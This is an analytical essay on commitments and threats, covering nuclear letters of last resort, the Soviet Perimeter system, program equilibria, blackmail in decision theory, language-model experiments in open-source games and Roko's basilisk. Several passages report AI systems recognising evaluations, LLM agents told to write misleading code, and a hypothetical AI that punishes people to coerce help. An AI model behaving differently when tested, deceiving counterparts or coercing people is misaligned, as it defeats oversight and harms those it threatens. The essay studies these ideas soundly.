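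Britain's declared policy adds little about what a crew would do if the government were destroyed. Britain says it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. A prime minister who had forbidden retaliation could repeat this without contradiction. The letters also matter only if no prime minister or deputy survives to give an order. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024), a post on a British defence blog, calls them "arguably far less important than people perhaps assume".

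### What prime ministers have said

An enemy trying to estimate how many prime ministers would retaliate has little evidence. David Cameron told an interviewer in 2025 that he had asked John Major how he had approached writing the letters, but Cameron did not reveal what he wrote in his own. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, told Hennessy that he would have given the order to launch if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said on *The Human Button* that he would have found it "very, very difficult indeed" to agree to using a nuclear weapon.

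A few days after Theresa May took office in 2016, an MP asked whether she would authorise a nuclear strike that could kill a hundred thousand people, and she said yes. But a prime minister who had secretly forbidden retaliation would have had good reason to give the same answer. An enemy learns more from a refusal, because a politician who privately meant to retaliate would have little reason to rule it out in public. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, had said in 2015 that he would never use nuclear weapons. If he had become prime minister, an enemy could have lowered its estimate of the chance of retaliation without seeing his letter.

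Officials destroy the letters unread, so nobody can count how many past prime ministers ordered retaliation, and a prime minister can't earn a reputation for resolve by ordering it or lose one by forbidding it. A prime minister who cares only about consequences will therefore see that the order deters nobody and will forbid retaliation. If the enemy expects every prime minister to reason this way, its estimate of the chance of retaliation falls to zero and the letters stop deterring it. Adolph and Wolfstetter's incumbents similarly lose their reputation when nobody can see their commitments.

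But the enemy can't be confident of that. Some prime ministers may think retaliation is just, and others may leave the choice to a commander who has probably lost his family. In the example, the enemy will be deterred if it thinks the chance of retaliation is even a little more than one in five.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders also feared an attack that would kill them before they could respond. The United States was developing submarine-launched missiles accurate enough to hit command posts and silos from close range, with only a few minutes' warning. The Soviet Perimeter system was a backup for sending the launch order. Its best-known component is a command missile, which carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcasts the order to other missiles as it flies over the country.

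Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, described its logic to *Wired* magazine in 2009. A senior official had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions. If a weapon seemed to have hit Soviet territory, it tested the communication links to the General Staff, the top military command. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down on the assumption that someone was still alive to order a launch. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes three officers there who would decide whether to fire the command missiles.

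Former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Perimeter could launch without those officers. General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that once someone had activated the system in a crisis, it would launch everything automatically when its sensors detected an attack. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said the same year that the Soviets had rejected automatic launch as too dangerous. In 1993 Viktor Surikov, who had helped to run a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

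RAND, an American research institute, has described Perimeter as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description fits either version, since the officers in the bunker were not national leaders. Yarynich, Hoffman and the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig all describe a human decision before launch, and theirs is now the more common view, but much of the evidence comes from what participants said years later.

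By most accounts, Perimeter entered service in January 1985, although Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser, said it was already working in the early 1980s. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, describes what appears to have been a test. On 13 November 1984, a missile took off from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western spy satellites recorded the launches, but they seemed ordinary and people soon forgot them. The Soviet Union tested missiles often, so the satellites would have recorded launches whether or not Perimeter existed.

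Outsiders learned about the system mainly in the early 1990s, when former officials talked to an American defence contractor and when Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution described it in *The New York Times*. By then it had been in service for about eight years.

### The *Dr. Strangelove* objection

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American general goes mad and sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has a doomsday machine, which nobody can switch off and which will automatically wipe out life on earth if a nuclear weapon hits Soviet soil. When Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, protests that the whole point of such a machine is lost if nobody knows about it, the ambassador explains that the Soviet premier had planned to announce it the following Monday.

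The objection applies to Perimeter as a deterrent for as long as the system stayed secret. An American planner in 1986 might have feared retaliation from Soviet submarines or surviving silo commanders, and that fear would have been part of q. But if he believed that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation, a system he had never heard of gave him no reason to reconsider. Perimeter would then have made the war worse without making it less likely.

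The objection no longer applies in the same way, because the Americans know about Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". In 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the system in a public message, and Donald Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

Yarynich gave a different reason for building Perimeter. A leader warned of an attack could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true and he died. *Wired* also quoted Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, who said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

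Soviet leaders had reason to worry about false warnings. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm. Instead of passing the warning up the chain of command, he waited for corroboration, which never came. If he had passed it on, the leaders would have had a few minutes to decide whether to launch, possibly by mistake, or wait and risk losing the ability to retaliate.

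Let g be the probability that a warning is real, L the harm of launching on a false one, and R the value the leader places on retaliating after a real attack. Without Perimeter, a leader who waits and turns out to be wrong loses the chance to retaliate, so he launches if

gR > (1 − g)L.

If Perimeter would retaliate after his death with probability h, waiting costs him much less, and he launches only if

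g(1 − h)R > (1 − g)L.

If R and L are equal, a leader without Perimeter launches whenever he thinks the warning is more likely real than false. If he has Perimeter and h is 0.9, he launches only if he is at least 91 per cent sure the warning is real.

This calculation does not depend on what the enemy knows. The extra time to wait is therefore part of V, the benefit of a commitment apart from its influence on the target, and could make Perimeter worth having even if p equals q.

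Suppose that over ten years there is a 2 per cent chance of a serious false warning, and that the leaders would launch in response half the time without Perimeter but one time in ten with it. Perimeter then lowers the chance of an accidental war by 0.8 percentage points. If such a war would mean a loss of 1,000, this reduces the expected loss by 8. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a real attack that kills the leaders, after which retaliation would add a further loss of 100. Retaliation then adds only 1 to the expected loss, so Perimeter is worth having although it deters nobody.

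Perimeter could also start a war by mistake. RAND lists three ways a nuclear war might start inadvertently: an early-warning system gives a false alarm, a conventional conflict near Russia escalates, or Perimeter falsely indicates an attack. In the example, Perimeter would do more harm than good if it had more than a 0.7 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake over the ten years. An official would have to switch it on first, but he would be most likely to do that in a crisis.

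The benefit also depends on the leaders wanting revenge. A leader who saw no point in retaliating after a real attack would set R at zero and would not launch on a doubtful warning, with or without Perimeter. Yarynich's explanation may also be incomplete and too favorable, since he had helped to build the system and gave the explanation long after the Cold War. It makes sense as a reason for the design, but it does not establish that any Soviet leader ever waited because of Perimeter.

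The aim of buying time does not explain why Soviet leaders kept the system secret. They could have announced it and still used it to buy time, and the announcement might also have deterred an attack. They may have kept it secret because they feared that the Americans would look for ways to disable it.

Britain gets some of the same benefit from its submarines. An enemy is unlikely to find the one on patrol, so a prime minister does not have to launch before a suspected attack arrives. Gower says the missiles are at several days' notice to fire in peacetime.

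### Leaving the enemy to guess

Some governments openly refuse to say how they would respond to an attack. The British government said in its 2021 review of defence and foreign policy that it would remain "deliberately ambiguous about precisely when, how and at what scale" it might use nuclear weapons. Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, has spoken of "creating the necessary doubt in our enemy's mind". He thinks this doubt depends partly on expertise in nuclear deterrence, and City AM's *Nuclear deterrent strategy ‘no longer fit for purpose’* quotes him in support of a call for more of that expertise.

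An enemy that weighs its average gains and losses will treat a known 30 per cent chance of retaliation the same as an even chance that the figure is zero or 60 per cent, so uncertainty alone does not deter it. Uncertainty can still help, because it stops the enemy from choosing to attack when the chance of retaliation is low.

Suppose the enemy gains 20 from a successful attack, loses 100 if Britain retaliates, and knows what proportion of prime ministers order retaliation. We can then compare secret letters with published ones that leave no doubt about what the submarine would do.

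| Prime ministers who order retaliation | Deterred if letters are secret | Deterred if letters are published |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Under 10% of prime ministers |
| 30% | Always | Under 30% of prime ministers |
| 60% | Always | Under 60% of prime ministers |

Secrecy helps if the average chance of retaliation is above the 20 per cent needed to deter the enemy. If three prime ministers in ten order retaliation, the chance is 30 per cent, and the enemy is deterred even under the seven who don't. If only one in ten orders it, the chance is 10 per cent, and secrecy does harm because the enemy is not deterred even under that one.

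A government can also be vague about what would provoke it. If it says it will retaliate only for an attack on its cities, an enemy learns that sinking a warship is safe. If it says nothing, the enemy has to allow for some chance of retaliation after either attack. But a government that would fight over the warship, and could prove it, does better to say so, because otherwise the enemy may wrongly guess that it wouldn't and sink the ship.

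Under deliberate ambiguity, the enemy knows that retaliation is possible and is deterred by its own estimate of the chance, while the government stays free to decide whether to retaliate. A secret commitment removes that freedom without changing the enemy's estimate. Perimeter did not create deliberate ambiguity in the 1980s, because American planners who had never heard of the system could not be uncertain about it.

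A government that won't say whether it would retaliate still has to give the enemy some public reason to think it might. Schelling's threatener could do this by visibly committing himself to punish with a set probability. Britain does it by making public that its submarines carry sealed orders and that their crews can launch. The orders work a little like Schelling's lottery, except that nobody, including the prime minister, chose the odds or knows what they are.

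## Agents that can read or predict each other's decision rules

Nobody but the prime minister reads the letters of last resort, so their wording cannot deter an enemy. Game theorists have also studied the opposite case, in which each side can read the exact rule the other will follow. In a program game, each player writes a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

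In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had in mind software that acts for people online, such as bidding agents on eBay. He applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The two programs then cooperate. If one player switched to a different program, the other's program would defect, and the player who switched would do worse. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by replacing only their own program.

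This cooperation depends on a threat to defect against anyone who submits a different text. In Tennenholtz's general theorem, the programs hold such a player's payoff as low as they can. An outcome can then be a program equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as he could get under that punishment.

Extortion can meet this condition. Let B be 100 and k be 10, as in the earlier examples, and suppose the target loses 30 by complying and 60 if the threatener punishes it. The threatener can hold the target to a loss of 60, so there is a program equilibrium in which the target complies and loses only 30. There is another in which the target refuses and the threatener does nothing. The theorem does not determine which one the players will reach.

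### A threat written as a program

A threatener acts after the target, so its program can be very short:

```
If the target refuses, punish it.
Otherwise, do nothing.
```

The target can submit a program that reads this one and works out how it would respond to each choice:

```
If the other program would punish a refusal but not compliance, comply.
Otherwise, refuse.
```

The target complies even though the threatener has announced nothing. If the threatener's program did nothing in either case, the target would refuse. So p is 1 and q is 0, and the threatener gets 100 by committing, without having to punish the target.

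A bluffer might submit this instead:

```
Print "I punish every refusal."
Do nothing.
```

The message does not change the second line, so the target refuses. The bluffer therefore loses the advantage over a committed threatener that he has when targets cannot tell the two apart.

The target must also know that the program it reads is the one that will run. In a program game, the computer ensures this. Outside program games, a threatener could display a harsh program and run a mild one, so the target would again have to decide whether to believe the threatener.

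The threatener can gain from a commitment even if only some targets read the program. If the targets that don't read it always refuse, q is zero, and the threatener gains from committing when p is above k/(B + k). That threshold is 10/110, so it is enough for slightly more than one target in eleven to read the program.

### How one program can judge another

Comparing texts is fragile, because an extra space makes two otherwise identical programs differ. A program can instead try to prove how its opponent will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other will find a proof.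 This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

The proof system proves only true statements, so no opponent can get DupocBot to cooperate and then defect against it. Similarly, a target that complied only after proving that the threatener would punish a refusal would never give in to a bluff. But it might ignore a genuine threat, because some true statements about a program may have no proof short enough for the search to find. A threatener facing such a target needs a program that both binds it and is easy to analyse.

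A third method is to run the other program and see what it does. If two programs each begin by running the other, neither will finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise simulating its opponent. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. The method also works on opponents whose code is hard to interpret.

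The short threatening program above doesn't cause this regress, because it waits for the target's choice and so doesn't need to predict it. The regress returns if the threatener reads the target's program before deciding whether to commit.

### When the target can only predict

Most targets have to predict what a threatener would do without reading its rule. Suppose the target's prediction is correct with probability x, whether or not the threatener has committed. Then r is x and f is 1 − x, and the gap becomes

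p − q = (2x − 1)(a − b).

If a target complies 50 per cent of the time when it predicts punishment and 20 per cent of the time when it does not, and its predictions are 70 per cent accurate, its compliance rate is 12 percentage points higher when the threatener will punish than when it will not.

To find the accuracy at which committing begins to pay, we can substitute p = b + x(a − b) into the condition (p − q)B > (1 − p)k and solve for x:

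x > [(a − b)B + (1 − b)k] / [(a − b)(2B + k)].

With B at 100, the required accuracy is as follows.

| Complies if it predicts punishment (a) | Complies if it does not (b) | Required accuracy, k = 10 | Required accuracy, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 52% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 71% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | Never pays |
| 30% | 20% | 86% | Never pays |

If the target is highly responsive and punishing does the threatener little harm, the threatener gains from committing even if the target predicts the commitment only slightly better than a coin toss would. In the cases marked "never pays", too many targets refuse even when certain the threatener will punish them.

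The target also has to trust its prediction. Complying is half as bad for it as being punished, so it should comply only if it thinks punishment is more likely than not. Suppose one threatener in ten has committed and the target's predictions are 80 per cent accurate. It then correctly predicts punishment in 8 per cent of all cases and wrongly predicts it in 18 per cent. A prediction of punishment is therefore right only 31 per cent of the time, so the target should ignore it. The target should act on its predictions only when they are more than 90 per cent accurate. If targets always believed their predictions, a threatener would gain from committing at an accuracy of 53 per cent.

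Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the pure-strategy equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, where players cannot read each other's programs. In a threat game where each side chooses its action directly, the target refuses and the threatener does nothing.

A target can learn only so much by testing a program, because the program can behave one way on the tests and another way everywhere else. The tests are informative only if the program can't distinguish them from the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them raise the same problem.

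They also simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma among eight programs, varying how much information each program received about which of the eight it was facing. In one version, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least 80 per cent probability to facing an opponent they would choose to cooperate with. When the evidence removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. This illustrates that a little more information can have a large effect if it changes the other side's choice, though the exact threshold depends on the programs in the simulation, and none of them made costly threats.

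### Targets that refuse

If the threatener can read the target's program too, the target may do best to submit one that refuses every threat. Then p and q are both zero, and a threatener who commits loses 10. A threatener who has read the program will not commit, so the target loses nothing.

A target can even make p smaller than q, for example by granting one polite request in five but never giving in to a threat. The threatener then earns 20 on average by asking politely and loses 10 by committing to punish.

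Refusing every threat is itself a commitment, and it helps the target only if threateners can detect it. Suppose a threatener predicts the target's policy with accuracy y and commits only if it expects compliance. A target that always complies loses 30y on average, while one that always refuses loses 60(1 − y). Refusing is better only if y is above two thirds, because below that threateners mistakenly punish the target too often.

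Flat refusal can also be wasteful if the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed accepting unfair demands just rarely enough that nobody profits by making them. Suppose two people can divide 10 dollars if they agree on how, and get nothing if they don't. The first thinks an equal split is fair, but the second demands 6 dollars. The first accepts with a probability just under 5/6, say 82 per cent. The second then gets 6 × 0.82 = 4.92 dollars on average, slightly less than the 5 he could have had by asking for an equal split. The first gets 3.28 dollars on average, compared with nothing if she always refused. If he demanded 8 dollars, she would accept with a probability just under 5/8.

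We can apply the same rule to a threatener who has no claim to anything. The target should comply just under k/(B + k) of the time, so that the threatener does not gain on average. This limit is one time in eleven if k is 10, and half the time if k is 100. When k is 100, a target that complies 49 per cent of the time loses about 45 on average when it faces a commitment, compared with 60 if it always refuses.

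A threatener who sees one refusal cannot tell whether the target's rule is to accept unfair demands five times in six or never. The rule can deter such demands only if the threatener can read it or has seen it applied many times.

### Commitment races

The threatener could also bind itself to punish every refusal without considering the target's policy. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger of a commitment race. Anyone who commits first can bully an agent that responds sensibly to other agents' commitments. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought through the consequences or learned what the others have done.

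Suppose each side chooses between two policies. The threatener's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Target always refuses | Target gives in to commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener always commits | −10, −60 | 100, −30 |
| Threatener commits only if the target will give in | 0, 0 | 100, −30 |

If the target sees the threatener's policy before choosing its own, the threatener does best by always committing, because the target will then give in. If the threatener sees the target's policy first, the target does best by always refusing, because the threatener will then leave it alone. If the threatener always commits and the target always refuses, each without seeing the other's policy, the threatener loses 10 and the target loses 60.

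Ignoring the target's policy is itself a commitment, so a threatener gains from it only if the target learns of it in time to be influenced. Suppose the target can tell that the threatener has committed, but not whether it would have done so whatever the target's policy. A threatener that always commits then gets the same 100 from targets that give in as one that checks the target's policy first, but it loses 10 whenever it meets a target that refuses.

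Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, avoid the race by assuming that players make binding commitments in a fixed order. In one of their games, Row chooses a row and Column chooses a column, and Row's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Column prefers left whatever Row does, so Row chooses top and both get 2. If Column can commit to choosing right whenever Row chooses top, Row does better by choosing bottom. Column then chooses left and gets 3. Compared with making no threat, Column gets 1 more if the threat works and 2 less if it has to carry it out, so it gains on average only if the threat works more than two-thirds of the time.

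Harrenstein and colleagues also describe a game in which each player would gain by convincing the other of a commitment. If both commit without convincing each other, both get zero, the worst outcome for either. They find that committing earlier is not always an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the player who visibly commits first loses.

### Recognising blackmail

A target that refuses all threats must be able to recognise them. Stuart Armstrong considered defining an action as blackmail if it would harm the blackmailer unless it changed the target's behaviour, and if the target would prefer that the blackmailer couldn't take it. In his example, which fits this definition, a baron threatens to publish love letters between him and a countess unless she gives him a valuable vase, even though publication would embarrass him as much as her.

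But the definition also covers things that look more like commerce. The countess owns one of a pair of sandals. The baron has no use for the other, but he considers buying it to sell to her at a high price. Buying it makes sense for him only if she pays, and she would rather buy it herself. If he already owns the sandal and vows to accept no less than 20 pieces of silver, the vow also fits the definition, though most people would call it hard bargaining.

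One could instead ask what the baron would do if he knew the countess would ignore him. He would not publish the letters, but he would not buy the sandal either. Another test is whether she would be better off if she had never dealt with him. This test allows him to sell her a sandal she could not have obtained otherwise, even at a high price, but it does not determine how they should divide the gain.

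A target that defines threats too broadly will refuse useful trades, while one that defines them too narrowly will give in to disguised threats. If the threatener can read the definition, it can design a demand that falls just outside it.

### What a blackmailed agent should do

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost each of them $1 million, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. But she can predict perfectly whether the victim will pay, and she starts the program only if she predicts that he or she will. The victim then receives her demand.

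For this blackmailer, B is 1,000 and k is 1,000,000, so even without perfect prediction she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of payment. Once the demand has arrived, a causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner would both pay, because the program is already running and losing 1,000 dollars is better than losing a million. Under functional decision theory, the form of policy evaluation that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the victim should refuse, because a perfect predictor would never have started the program against someone whose rule was to refuse.

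In Soares and Fallenstein's case of the automated trader, by contrast, the causal reasoner joins the functional reasoner in refusing to pay, because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. A causal reasoner therefore pays only if paying would prevent the harm, which makes him a good target for a threat that will be carried out automatically if he refuses.

The case for refusing is weaker if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose she always blackmails people who would pay, so they lose $1,000. People who would refuse lose $1 million if she wrongly predicts that they will pay. Refusing is the better policy only if she makes that mistake with fewer than one refuser in a thousand.

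The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has criticised functional decision theory on this point. He thinks that someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, should obviously pay. Being known as someone who would refuse might have prevented the blackmail, but the victim no longer has that option. Like Lewis on nuclear retaliation, Schwarz grants that such a disposition can be useful, but denies that this makes it rational to act on the disposition once the blackmail has happened. He adds that a causal reasoner with a vengeful streak would seldom face blackmail either.

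Defenders of functional decision theory reply that the blackmailer predicted the choice the victim makes when he receives the demand. If he would make an exception once the demand arrived, she would have predicted that and targeted him. This reply works well if the blackmailer predicts accurately. If she blackmails many refusers by mistake, a functional reasoner would also pay, because refusing would then be the worse policy. The theory also has to specify what would have happened if a rule had produced an answer other than its actual one, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of this.

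The two sides can agree that a threatener should not commit if it can predict that the target will refuse, whether or not the target is being rational.

### Facts that the program does not reveal

Even when both sides can read each other's programs, they may not know each other's circumstances. A union may verify that an employer pays whenever it can afford to, but still not know whether the employer has the money now. The employer could open its accounts to prove that it is short of money, but the union might use what it learned to demand more later.

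In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make their disclosures conditional on each other's commitments. The employer's program could open the accounts only if the union's program would use them just to decide whether to excuse the employer. DiGiovanni and Clifton give conditions under which such agents can reach outcomes that capture all joint gains, even though they start with private information.

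This could make a threat less wasteful. Suppose one target in ten cannot comply and the other nine do. A threatener that punishes every failure to comply gets an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89. If it could reliably identify and excuse the targets that cannot comply, it would get 90, and those targets would each avoid a loss of 60. But it has to commit to excusing only targets that truly cannot comply, or the others would also claim that they cannot.

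### Language models as readers and authors

Language models can now do some of the reading that program games require. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested several models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, and the experimenters checked the predictions by running the code. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and still 84 per cent of the time when every other name was also replaced with a meaningless string. It could therefore usually judge a program by how it worked, as a target must do to expose a bluff.

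In the example where one threatener in ten has committed, 88 per cent would still be just short of the 90 per cent the target needs. Predicting punishment might be harder or easier than predicting cooperation, and newer models may well do better. The models were less accurate when strategies used randomness, which could be a problem for anyone relying on a rule like Yudkowsky's.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and one in which players collect coins on a grid. Each pairing played ten matches, and each match lasted ten rounds of programming. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The new program could also read the opponent's current code while running.

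The experimenters told some agents to deceive their opponents where that would help. According to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, only these agents often wrote code designed mainly to mislead. These agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. This is weak evidence that deception fails when the code is visible, since the deceptive programs may simply have been poor.

The agents' programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents relied more on rewriting their own programs in response to what the opponent had done. An opponent's previous program is less reliable evidence than its current one, because the opponent may have replaced it. A threatener could exploit this by submitting a program that punishes refusals in one round and a milder one in the next.

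In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced code with strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes all of it, and the other player has no say. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

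A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, came first, and eight of the nine strategies shared with it. The strategy that always takes came last, and only the strategy that always shares shared with it. Dictators therefore responded strongly to the strategies they could read. But a dictator earns more by taking than by sharing, so punishing a selfish player raises the dictator's own payoff, and k is negative. The experiment does not show whether a model would carry out a threat that lowered its own payoff, or give in to one.

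Cooperation Coalition and Chivalry are both strategies that punish on behalf of others. Cooperation Coalition takes from anyone it considers too generous to exploiters, including the strategy that always shares. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. When the two met, each could read the other's principles in full, and each took everything from the other.

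## A future AI that would punish people who did not help create it

In a program game, both programs exist before either player moves, but the threat Roko described on the forum LessWrong in July 2010 would come from an agent nobody had built yet. He suggested that a benevolent superintelligent AI might have precommitted to punish people who had known about threats to human survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would lead people to give more now, making such an AI more likely to be built.

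Roko meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that would pursue human goals while allowing for moral progress. When another user said the threat would bring a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted an AI that could not use punishment as an incentive for people who were reducing the risks. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which drew far more attention to it. People called the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a glance, because hearing it supposedly put you in danger.

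The AI is the threatener, and people comply by helping. B is what their help is worth to the AI, and k is what it loses by spending resources on punishment. Roko's AI would spare people who had never heard of the risks. They could not have responded to a threat they had never considered, so for them p equals q and the AI would only lose by punishing them. Roko expected the AI to single out people who had thought about his argument, because they would be best able to work out what it would do.

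### Alice and Bob

Discussions of the argument often reduce it to two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob is a program that someone will run after Alice acts. He does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows his source code and is certain that someone will run it, so she leaves the money even though Bob does not yet exist and has sent her no message.

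If Bob's code would have left her alone, Alice would have read that too and kept her money. So p is 1 and q is 0, as in a program game where the target can read the threatener's program.

Whether Bob's code contains the threat depends on his decision theory. If he is a causal reasoner, he will see no point in punishing anyone once he is running, because the money will already be there or not. Alice can foresee this from his code, so she leaves him nothing. Bob might instead follow timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed before functional decision theory, or Wei Dai's related updateless decision theory. He would then reason that Alice, by working out what his code does, has in effect already run a copy of it. His rule determines both her forecast and his later action, so he may have a reason to punish. Alice still might not pay, because she may have a policy of refusing threats.

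Alice also has to think that Bob is likely to exist. With the earlier losses of 30 for complying and 60 for being punished, she should comply only if the chance that he will exist is above one half.

In Roko's version, helping makes the AI more likely to exist, so if everybody refused, there might be no AI to punish them. The user bogus made this point in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion that followed a 2014 comic strip mentioning the basilisk. Another user, Jiro, replied that the threat might only make people build the AI sooner. The AI would then exist whether or not any particular person had helped, and it could punish those who had refused. A third user, wedrifid, added that refusing does not protect you if others give in and build it.

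### Punishment for a decision already made

Most commenters on Roko's post rejected the argument. They objected that once the AI exists, everyone has already helped or failed to help, so punishing anyone would waste resources. Punishment cannot physically cause a better outcome in the past. Yudkowsky made the same objection on Reddit in 2014.

He did not think this objection settled the matter, because it relies on causal decision theory. Under that theory, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once should both defect, but he and many others think rational players could sometimes do better. Most ways of justifying cooperation there would also weaken the causal objection to Roko's argument.

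DanArmak, another participant in the 2014 discussion, asked why the argument needed an unusual decision theory. People design tools to do what they want, so they could design an AI that rewarded its builders or punished everyone else. They might do so because they feared that somebody else would build one first. Such an AI would punish people because its builders designed it to, even if it gained nothing by punishing them.

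The causal objection does not apply to this AI, but its builders now make the commitment, and they live at the same time as the people they want to influence. They can publish the design and let others inspect it. If they can't convince anyone that the design is real, they do no better by building a punishing AI than by claiming to have built one. DanArmak saw no strong reason to think anybody would build it.

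### Punishing and only seeming likely to punish

Yudkowsky's other objection in 2014 was that an AI trying to blackmail people would much prefer that they believe the threat without it having to follow through. It would have a reason to punish only if people could tell whether it would. He thought nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough about a future AI to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried to be.

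Yudkowsky had already made a similar point in his 2010 reply to Roko. He wrote that thinking about such AIs in sufficient detail was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out their threats. A commitment can change the probability that a person helps only if the person's choice depends on what the AI would actually do. Yudkowsky identified this condition, but he did not compare the probabilities with and without a commitment.

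We can compare three policies for the AI: punish everyone who did not help, only seem likely to punish them, or do neither. Let B be 100 and k be 10, as before. Suppose 30 per cent of people help if they expect punishment, and 10 per cent if they don't. The AI's average payoff per person then depends on what people can find out before they decide whether to help.

| What people can tell | Punish | Only seem likely to punish | Neither |
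|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI will really punish | 23 | 10 | 10 |
| Only whether it seems likely to punish | 23 | 30 | 10 |
| Nothing, but they fear it anyway | 23 | 30 | 30 |

An AI that punishes gets 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23. If people cannot distinguish it from one that only seems likely to punish, the second AI gets the same help and, by not punishing, avoids losing (1 − p)k = 7. As with a nuclear power deciding whether to mean its threats, q in the inequality must be the chance that people comply with a bluffer. Even if fear of punishment makes people help much more, that does not give the AI a reason to punish unless people can detect a bluff.

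It is also unclear how an AI that does not exist could give people an impression of how it will behave. In the 2014 discussion, Vaniver said that a person can get the impression from observing a real agent that it will punish without thinking about the consequences. A real agent can encourage that impression by acting the part, but a hypothetical one has no control over how people reason about it. Vaniver accepted that people might still form a false impression of it by reasoning badly. Shmi thought the problem was much the same in both cases, because you always have to judge whether an agent means what it says and will not change its mind.

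Vaniver's distinction makes the third row of the table the most realistic. People who fear the AI mostly got the idea from other people's forum posts and magazine articles. The AI did not write these and does not have to do anything to keep people believing the threat. Once it exists, it can do whatever it would have done if nobody had thought of the threat, and this will not change how much help it received.

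### Averaging over possible worlds

In the same discussion, Jiro gave the strongest defence of Roko's argument. Jiro accepted that an AI gains nothing by punishing a person who has already refused, but argued that it can commit to punishing before it knows who refused. It then has to consider both the worlds where people gave in because it was the kind of AI that punishes and the worlds where they refused and it has to punish them at a loss. If the gains outweigh the losses on average, it should commit. Jiro concluded that people can predict this, so they should expect the AI to have committed.

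Jiro's condition concerns what the AI knows, so it does not matter that people act first. The AI may still not know what they decided, just as the player in Newcomb's problem does not know what is in the closed box.

The inequality uses averaging, which is the right way to evaluate a commitment made in ignorance. But Jiro's condition ensures only that the AI doesn't know what people did, and this doesn't make people more likely to help an AI that will punish them for not helping. A union is equally ignorant if it binds itself to a strike when it hasn't yet opened the employer's letter, but it gains nothing by this if the employer wrote the letter without any idea of what the union would do.

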